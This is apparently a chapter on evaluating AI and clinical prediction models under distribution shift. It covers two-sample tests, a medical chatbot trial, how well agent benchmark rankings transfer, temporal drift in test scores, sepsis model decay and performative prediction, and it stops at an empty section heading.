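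With real text, the similarity usually decreases smoothly with the distance d between two embeddings, for example as exp(−d²/2w²), where the tester chooses the width w. Under this kernel, MMD is zero only if the embedded texts have the same distribution. It can therefore detect differences that leave the averages unchanged, such as when an evaluation set contains only very short and very long messages while live messages are all of medium length.

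Two samples from the same distribution will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the tester pools the texts, shuffles the labels that record where each came from, and recomputes MMD many times. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This method assumes that the texts are exchangeable, which fails when messages from the same customer resemble each other. If 2,000 messages come from only 50 customers, the tester should therefore keep each customer's messages together and shuffle the labels by customer.

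The kernel test has the same weakness as the embedding it uses, and its result also depends on the choice of width w. MMD is close to zero, and the test misses real differences, if w is so small that each text resembles only itself or so large that all texts look alike.

The classifier test replaces the kernel with a trained model. The tester labels each text by its source, trains a classifier on part of the pool to tell the sources apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can be expected to do better than guessing. For example, if the held-out part has 2,000 cases, half from each source, the standard error under guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or 1.12 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% would then be about 4.5 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well roughly four times in a million.

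The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. With equal numbers of evaluation and live inputs, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½ × this distance. An accuracy of 55% therefore implies a distance of at least 10%, or about 6% after allowing for sampling error.

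None of this shows that the difference is harmful. If the phone company's app adds "Sent from the app" to every live message, a classifier can tell the two sources apart with 100% accuracy while the chatbot answers as well as before. Under covariate shift, error rates on the two distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between them. But the classifier gives only a lower bound on that distance, because a better one might separate the sources further. Its accuracy therefore doesn't limit how much the error rates can differ.

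The collections can differ even when the result is close to 50%. Suppose 1% of live messages concern a new handset that the evaluation set lacks, and everything else is the same. The best possible classifier would score 50.5%, less than half a standard error above chance with 2,000 held-out cases, so the test would usually miss the change. Yet if the chatbot fails on all of those messages and on 4% of the others, its error rate has risen from 4% to about 5%. Detecting the change 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 62,000 held-out cases. Comparing inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as the shortened return period, however large the sample.

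Reporting the classifier's accuracy with its margin of error is therefore more informative than reporting that a test "passed". The tester can then look at the live inputs that the classifier most confidently distinguishes from the evaluation set and have people grade the system's answers to them.

In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods for detecting shifts in data. They altered image datasets, for example by adding noise or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change. Two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained image classifier did best. Classifiers trained to tell the original data from the altered data tended to help describe what had changed and whether the change was harmful. The tests on classifier outputs do not transfer directly to chatbots, which write free text rather than output a short list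 of class probabilities.

### A medical trial in which matching inputs was not enough

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to large language models (LLMs) that give medical advice. It divides the assumptions behind a benchmark into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for example that patients' questions resemble the ones doctors wrote for the test, or that a patient describes the whole case in one message. A tester can check these by collecting real conversations and comparing the distribution of prompts and responses with the benchmark's. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, for example that patients follow the advice, so a tester cannot confirm them from conversations alone.

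Raman and colleagues describe passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong, since a benchmark can fail because of a harmless difference like the app's signature. The test is also easy to pass with a small sample. They have better evidence that passing is not sufficient, from a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant received up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four arms. In three of them, participants consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command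 R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers collected 600 responses in each arm.

The trial had two main measures. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and the choice counted as correct if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on. Participants also named the medical conditions they considered relevant, and this answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on a list compiled by four other doctors. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models and scored their answers.

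| | Model alone | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of successfully naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing the level of care.

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate where accuracy was lost. When they replaced the doctors' complete descriptions with single messages written by participants, the models' accuracy in identifying conditions fell from 95% to 83%. With full back-and-forth conversations, it fell to 64%. The participants' final answers were right 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues therefore attribute 31 points of the loss to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions. On this estimate, the models would have scored 64% on a benchmark that perfectly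 reproduced the participants' conversations, almost twice the accuracy that the participants achieved.

Bean and colleagues counted how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, and found that they did so in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. By that count, about 26 points of the loss came before the chatbot named the condition and about 34 points came after. The exact split is uncertain, but a large part of the loss came after the model had already given a useful answer.

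The transcripts show how this happened. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all conversations, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of which were correct. The conditions participants picked were correct only slightly more often.

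The trial is limited evidence about medical chatbots today because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. The scoring also favours long lists, because one correct condition is enough. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the gap may reflect short answers rather than poor understanding. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

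The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. They selected 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using them. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. In 300 further conversations, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. With only ten scenarios per model, the trial gives imprecise estimates of these relationships, but it offers little support for using simulated patients in place of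 people.

Outcome assumptions can also fail when a tester measures what is easy to measure instead of the outcome that matters. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers preferred notes written with an LLM's help, but their decisions about which patients to test for conditions such as malaria did not improve.

### Whether agent rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between two agents needs only a ranking, but it has to hold on tasks outside the benchmark. Researchers usually check this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the agents in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Patel and colleagues report in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that Bandel and colleagues analysed six varied agent benchmarks and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.85 would be good enough for many purchases, but one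 of 0.32 would be of little use.

Similarity between the tasks seems to explain part of the spread. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of visual understanding for agents and compares its model rankings with those of more general tests. The correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (reasoning about images), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (reading charts). But rankings of 12 models on the benchmark's spatial planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with their rankings on an interactive test of physical spatial tasks.

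Rankings also agree better when they combine many benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues computed capability scores from their 30 benchmarks, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with that of Epoch AI's capability index, which also pools many tests. Pooling averages out the peculiarities of single benchmarks, which makes it useful for comparing general ability but less useful to a company with one particular use in mind.

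The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on the range of models compared. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to the benchmark, and that the specific part has a variance of 1. Among models of very different strength, where general ability has a variance of 9, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 9/10. Among the leading models, where the variance of ability might be 1, the same two benchmarks will have a correlation of 1/2. Buyers usually choose among the leading models, so a correlation computed over both weak and strong models overstates how much a ranking will help them.

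In a competition for agents that manage industrial equipment, the ranking on the public leaderboard transferred poorly to a hidden test on types of equipment that the teams had not seen (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). Teams improved how the agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a given plan in the other. Every team had to use the same language model.

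| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the teams' ranking on the public leaderboard partly carried over to the hidden test, although scores fell by 11 points. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

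The data are too thin to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance. Each test had only 11 scenarios, and the leader fell from eight correct to five. On a test of that size, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 55% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, enough to change the order of teams that all use the same model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which shares an author with the retrospective, gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive.

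Rankings are more reliable within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests, on eight agent benchmarks, how well a subset of tasks predicts results on the full set. The predicted order of the agents stayed accurate under test conditions where predictions of their scores became much worse. This supports running fewer tasks to save money, but it is weaker support for relying on the ranking in deployment, because the subset and the full set come from the same source.

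*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging rankings of agents by how well they predict the agents' order on new cases. One check would hold out some scenarios at random. A harder one would rank agents on, say, chillers and test whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps. A third would reword the requests without changing their meaning. The paper's authors have specified this study but not run it. All three checks use only one benchmark, and they have no data connecting rankings to results in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent.

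## How test scores age as the world changes

An evaluation set that matches this month's live inputs may be a poor match for next year's, because products, customers and events change. Researchers call a distribution that changes over time non-stationary, and the change itself drift. The pace of drift determines how old a test case can be and still help with a forecast, whether the drift is a covariate, label or concept shift.

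### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Sudden drift happens at an identifiable moment, such as the day the phone company shortens its return period. The tester can keep older cases on topics the change doesn't affect. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists several medical examples. In one, a model built on one edition of the international diagnosis codes may become inaccurate when a hospital adopts the next edition, because the definitions differ.

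Under gradual drift, old cases slowly lose their value. Finlayson and colleagues mention statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that caused the estimates of cardiovascular risk models to differ from patients' actual risk. Doctors took up the drugs over many years, so no single date separates the usable records from the outdated ones.

Recurring drift follows a cycle. Suppose a phone company's chatbot answers 80% of messages correctly in most months but only 74% in December, when people ask about gifts. November's score would then overestimate December's by 6 points, while the previous December's score would be about right. A tester with less than a year of records can't tell this pattern from a sudden decline.

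Deployed systems can also cause drift themselves, which needs separate treatment. The methods below assume that the change comes from outside.

### Splitting past data at random or by date

Developers usually test a system on a random sample of past cases held out from training. When cases drift over time, this overestimates how well the system will perform in real use, because the training data include cases from the same weeks as the test cases. In real use, the system has no training data from the week it is working in.

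For example, each month might bring new products and faults that account for 5% of messages in that month and in every later one. The system answers 90% of messages correctly when its training data cover the topic and 40% when they don't. If the developer splits a year's messages at random, almost every topic in the test set also appears in the training set, so the system scores about 90%. If the developer trains on the first 11 months and tests on the twelfth, the score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. Three months after the training data end, new topics make up 15% of messages and accuracy is 82.5%. A developer who needs three months to release a system should therefore leave the same gap between the training and test periods.

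The two kinds of test can give very different scores. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model that predicts which hospital infections will resist every antibiotic. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the same data, the model scored 0.924 on infections from 2020–2023. On 60 infections from 2024, the same model scored 0.586, with a 95% interval of 0.468 to 0.695, so it may have been no better than guessing.

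The share of resistant infections also fell, from 75.7% to 37.6%, but that alone can't explain the drop in AUROC, which compares one patient from each group and so doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Either the infections within each group had changed, or the model had learned peculiarities of the earlier data that cross-validation didn't reveal.

A split by date can also show that a model ages slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested every model on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUROC, 0.881.

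One split by date tests only one period, which may be unusual. The tester can repeat the test with several cut-off dates, each time using only what was available before the cut-off. Financial analysts call this backtesting.

### How many months of scores to average

A tester who grades some live cases every month can average the monthly scores to estimate next month's accuracy. Averaging more months reduces noise but includes older months, when accuracy was further from what it will be next month. The best number of months to average depends on how fast the drift is and how many cases the tester grades each month.

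Suppose a system's accuracy is near 80% and drifts by 0.5 percentage points a month in one direction. A tester grades 200 random cases a month and forecasts next month's accuracy by averaging the last k monthly scores. These scores are 1 to k months older than the forecast month, so the true accuracies behind them differ from next month's by 0.5, 1, …, 0.5k points. The forecast's bias is the average of these differences, 0.5 × (k + 1)/2 = 0.25(k + 1) points.

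The average rests on 200k cases, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 200k, or 8/k in squared percentage points. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

E(k) = 0.0625(k + 1)² + 8/k.

| Months averaged | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 3.56 |
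| 6 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 4.40 |
| 12 | 3.25 | 0.82 | 11.23 |

Four months is the best window, though three or five months are nearly as good. A full year has the smallest standard error in the table but about three times the squared error of four months. A 95% interval computed from the year's 2,400 cases would extend only 1.6 points either side of the average, which is half the bias.

In general, if d is the monthly drift and v is the variance of one month's score, the best window is roughly the cube root of 2v/d². Here, 2v/d² is 2 × 8 / 0.25 = 64, so the best window is about 4 months. With eight times as many cases a month, it would be half as long. Testers with large monthly samples should therefore rely less on old ones.

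If the drift is steady, the tester could instead fit a straight line to the scores and extend it by a month. This removes the bias but adds noise, because the slope is uncertain. In the example, a line through four months has an expected squared error of 12, far worse than the simple average. A line through 12 months has one of 3.0, slightly better than the best average. But the tester would have to be confident that the drift had been steady for a year and would continue.

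### Letting the data choose the window

The formula requires the speed of the drift, which testers rarely know. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method that chooses a window without knowing that speed. For every window, the method computes the average score and a margin for noise, which depends on the number of cases and how much their results vary. It then compares each window's average with the averages of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the method counts the excess as evidence of bias. It adds each window's largest excess to its margin and chooses the window with the smallest total.

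Suppose a system was 90% accurate until three months ago and has been 80% accurate since, and the tester grades 2,000 cases a month. The table uses a margin of two standard errors, which is simpler than Han and colleagues' margin, and assumes that each monthly score equals the true accuracy.

| Window | Average score | Margin | Largest excess | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80.0% | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
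| 3 months | 80.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 82.5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 87.5% | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The method correctly picks three months. With only 200 cases a month, however, the margins are about three times as wide and hide part of the change, so the method picks six months and estimates an accuracy of 85%, which is 5 points too high. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most three times the smallest sum of bias and margin for any window. This guarantee is useful when margins are narrow, but it allows large errors when cases are few.

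Han and colleagues tested their adaptive method on the harder problem of choosing among several models. In one experiment, the models estimated what share of new machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv concerned deep learning. The share drifted slowly and there were only five validation papers a week, so long windows worked well. A window of 64 weeks gave an average excess error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0067 for one week and 0.0024 for the adaptive method. In another experiment, the models predicted apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. A window of four months had the lowest error, 0.069, and the longest window had the highest, 0.095. The adaptive method's error was 0.071. The adaptive method wasn't the best on either dataset, but it avoided the worst choices on both. In these experiments, they set one term of the noise margin to zero, so their guarantee doesn't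 strictly cover the results.

To compare two models, the method uses the difference between their losses on each case. That difference can be stable even when both scores drift. If harder questions lower both models' accuracy by 10 points, for example, the gap between them stays the same, so the tester can average it over a long window.

The method only uses windows that end in the present, so it can't use last December's cases to judge this December without including the months between. Han and colleagues leave seasons and trends to future work. Their method estimates current accuracy, so a forecast for a later month needs to allow for further drift.

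### Drift in web text

Thomas and colleagues measured how much text on the web changes, using FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three collections that developers train language models on. All three draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but filter it differently. The researchers sorted the pages by year, from 2013 to 2022 for DCLM and from 2013 to 2025 for FineWeb.

Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics, the mix of parts of speech and the average embedding moved further from their 2013 values almost every year. For scale, Thomas and colleagues compared the embedding distances with the distances between collections. The embedding drift within one collection reached about the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, or half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM.

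Part of the measured drift came from changes in what Common Crawl collected. The sharpest changes occurred in 2017, when the archive widened its coverage to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb that year and tripled in the other two collections. A company that compares its logs from two years can similarly mistake a change in which conversations it records for a change in the conversations themselves. Text written by language models may explain some of the latest changes, since a detector's estimates of the amount of such text rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but most of the trends began years earlier.

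To find out whether this drift affects models, the researchers trained a separate language model on each year of each collection. The models all had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted text from every year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

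excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s.

The excess loss increased smoothly with the number of years between training and test. For a given pair of years, it was larger on average when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one, which is the direction that matters in deployment.

A likely reason is that pages can describe events from before they were written, but not after. The wider crawl may also have contributed. Training on varied data and testing on a narrower set often works better than the reverse, as it did with the students' and Census workers' digits. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

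### Predicting scores on dated test cases

Drift in text doesn't necessarily change a model's scores on practical tasks, so Thomas and colleagues also assembled 12 datasets in which each test case has a date. The datasets range in size from about 4,000 to 2 million cases. They include questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, patents granted between 2006 and 2024, and software vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2025. The researchers ran 13 open-weight models on them. They tested six of these both with and without extended reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of 19.

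Each model stayed the same, and only the dates of the test cases varied. The score from the year before the target was the best predictor, and errors increased steadily as the scores got older, up to a lag of eight years. Monthly scores also lost predictive value gradually over 48 months, and the largest errors grew most.

Scores did not always fall with time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on questions about later news but worse at matching citations in later scientific papers to the right paper. Later news may have left more text online for the models to learn from, and later papers may have longer reference lists to choose from, but Thomas and colleagues did not test either explanation. On both tasks, recent scores predicted the next year's score better than old ones.

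The researchers then compared ways of forecasting a model's next score from its past scores. Their baseline was the pooled mean, which gives every past year or month equal weight. The simplest alternative repeats the latest score. Exponential smoothing averages all past scores, with weights that shrink by a fixed factor for each step into the past. They also tested Chronos-2, a neural network other researchers had trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

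| Forecast | Average error, yearly (points) | Average error, monthly (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Compared with the pooled mean, using the latest score as the forecast reduced average error by 35% for yearly forecasts and 20% for monthly ones. Chronos-2 reduced it by 37% and 38%. The absolute gains are about one percentage point. They also depend on the choice of baseline, because the pooled mean covers at least five years of yearly scores and few benchmarks combine questions over so long a period.

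The trade-off between noise and bias helps explain why the latest score did well by year and less well by month. The medical summarisation dataset has 10,000 cases a year. For a model that passes 80% of them, two yearly scores would typically differ by less than half a point by chance. With only about 740 usable cases a month, two monthly scores would typically differ by about 1.7 points. Averaging several months removes some of that noise, which is why exponential smoothing beat the latest monthly score.

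Better forecasts did not always lead to better choices between models. For yearly data, choosing by the latest score or with Chronos-2 found the best model more often than choosing by the pooled mean. Both methods also roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available. For monthly data, Chronos-2 still helped, but choosing by the latest score was worse than choosing by the pooled mean.

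Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each forecast's error into two parts. One part is the average error across all 19 models in that month, which may be high, for example, because the month's questions were unusually hard. It is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. Removing it shrinks the latest score's advantage over the pooled mean in monthly forecasts from 20% to 3%, and that of Chronos-2 from 38% to 23%. Most of the latest monthly score's advantage therefore didn't help in choosing a model.

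However, rankings based on old scores can be outdated. The worst such failure in the study was on a dataset of arXiv paper titles. Choosing by the pooled mean selected Llama 3.1 70B for all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning was the best model in ten of them.

How quickly evaluations go out of date also varies by field. In a further experiment, the researchers trained some models on all web text up to a certain year and others on only the last five years of it, then used past evaluations to predict which would do better the following year. Predictions from the latest evaluation were correct 97% of the time. Predictions from five-year-old evaluations were correct only 51% of the time on general web text, about the same as chance, but remained reliable on medical abstracts and arXiv papers.

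Most of the test cases in the main experiment date from before the models finished training, so the models had often been trained on text about the "future" years that the researchers predicted. To address this weakness, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. They took results for 28 models on 1,055 problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. Predicting the next month's score from the pooled mean gave an average error of 15.5 points, while predicting it from the latest score gave 8.5, a reduction of 45%. The reduction was still 39% when both the history and the targets were limited to months after each model's training cutoff.

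Memorised problems therefore can't explain the whole advantage of recent scores on LiveCodeBench. But the benchmark has only about 44 problems a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of 7.5 points, and much of the remaining 8.5-point error may be noise. Changes in the benchmark's problems also may not resemble changes in what programmers ask for at work.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

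Forecasts based on past scores fail when something happens that has no precedent in the records. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital switched the alerts off. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the patient population and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms. The change in how fever related to bacterial sepsis was concept shift.

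*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before the first case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, so the share flagged would be expected to rise. But if hospitals had only lost patients who triggered no alerts, the share would have risen to 14%, and the number of alerts would not have risen.

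Wong and colleagues found a heavier burden on staff, but they did not measure accuracy, so how many of the alerts were false is unknown. Choosing a different window would not have helped the hospital forecast this change, because every earlier month predated the pandemic.

Researchers have since tested a newer sepsis model on live patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers several US health systems and uses data collected immediately after each system introduced the model. This is more realistic than testing on old records, but the data come only from when the model was new, so they provide no evidence about how it will age.

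### Slow decline in clinical models

Sepsis models also become less accurate over time without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one.

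Whether a tester notices such a decline depends on the measure. AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. A model can lose its calibration and still rank patients as well as before, in which case its AUROC won't show the decline.

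In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia to predict which patients would need admission. They then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023, a total of 455,496 visits. The average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the original data. But the hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, and the model's forecast of how many beds it would need was off by an average of 7.4 a day. The average error per quarter ranged from 0.5 to 13.1 beds.

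The two results are compatible because small errors in the same direction add up. The hospital received about 208 emergency patients a day. If the model overstated each patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, the ranking would be unchanged, but the forecast would be 7.4 beds too high. Performance was worst in early 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in routine use for 18 to 24 months and found a similar pattern. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds during that time. The AUROC of one system, which predicted sepsis, was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when the predictions are too extreme, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. A tester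 who looked only at AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months.

The decline in calibration was associated more with missing and late data, such as recent vital signs that staff had not yet entered, than with changes in the patients' demographics. This suggests that a hospital can cause drift by changing how it keeps records, even if it treats the same kinds of patients. The evidence comes from one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not identify the systems, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

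Retraining the Australian model every six months cut its average error from 7.4 to 4.0 beds a day, but the error still grew over the six years. Retraining every three months was no better. Williams and colleagues note that each retraining used all the data since 2016, so only a small part of the training data reflected recent changes in admissions. They suggest trying shorter training windows, which would involve the same trade-off between noise and bias as an average of past scores.

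## When a deployed system changes its own inputs

The pandemic that disrupted the sepsis alerts came from outside the hospital, but a deployed system can also change the cases it receives. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The resulting change in the deployment distribution is a performative shift.

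### A distribution that depends on the model

The definition of expected loss in the first section used a single distribution P. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people act on that model's predictions. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution it produces:

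PR(θ) = average loss of model θ over cases drawn from D(θ).

A test before release cannot directly measure a model's loss on the inputs it will face once deployed. If a company collected its test cases while model A was running, testing model B on those cases estimates B's loss on D(A), the distribution of inputs when A is deployed, but after release B will face D(B). Logged conversations have the same flaw, since what a user writes next depends on the earlier model's replies.

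Perdomo and colleagues define two ways for a model to be good under these conditions. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the distribution that the first model produces, so retraining on its own live data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the distribution that it produces.

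### When retraining settles down

Suppose a firm publishes a forecast θ of some average, and the actual average is 10 + 0.5θ because people who see a higher forecast act in ways that raise the outcome. Before the firm publishes anything, the average is 10. A model fitted to those records predicts 10 and is unbiased on any random sample of them. Once the firm publishes that prediction, the average becomes 15. The firm retrains and publishes 15, and the average rises to 17.5. The table also shows the results for a coefficient of 1.2.

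| Round | Forecast (0.5) | Actual average | Forecast (1.2) | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

Each of these models looks unbiased on the newest data available before its release. With a coefficient of 0.5, the error after release halves each round, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, and the forecasts approach 20. A forecast of 20 is performatively stable because it comes true: 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a coefficient of 1.2, the error grows from 12 to 14.4 to 17.3. A self-confirming forecast still exists, at −50, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. In this case, relying on the latest data makes the forecast worse each time, although it worked well for the slow drift in the last section.

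The coefficient can also be negative, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam. With a coefficient of −0.5, the forecasts go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and converge to 6.67, alternating above and below it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result with three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters. They measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

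ε < γ/β.

After each round, the distance to that model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For a single published number and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, so the error halves each round.

The theorem requires smooth reactions, and retraining can fail if any of its conditions is missing. When people react abruptly, there may be no stable model to find. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised pandemic example in which policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Infections are low with distancing and high without it. Any forecast above one half is therefore too high and any other is too low, so no single probability can be right. Forecasting separately for each policy solves this, because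 "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers decide.

### Lower loss without better predictions

In the first example, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when a model can make outcomes more predictable, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. To put their example in terms of people, suppose an outcome would happen to 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size, but predictions also affect the actual rates. For every 10 percentage points by which a prediction differs from 50%, the actual rate moves another 2 points in the same direction.

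The stable model predicts rates of 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Although its predictions are off by nearly 7 points, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions make the outcomes more predictable.

A later article with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), explains that a firm can reduce its loss by predicting better or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict or more profitable. How much it can reduce its loss by steering depends on what the literature calls its performative power. A fall in the live error rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned anything new about people.

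Calibration isn't enough either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that perfectly calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation between people. Suppose each person's outcome happens with the published probability. A model that gives everyone 50% is then perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart, while one that gives half of them 100% and the other half 0% is right every time.

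### People respond to the rule

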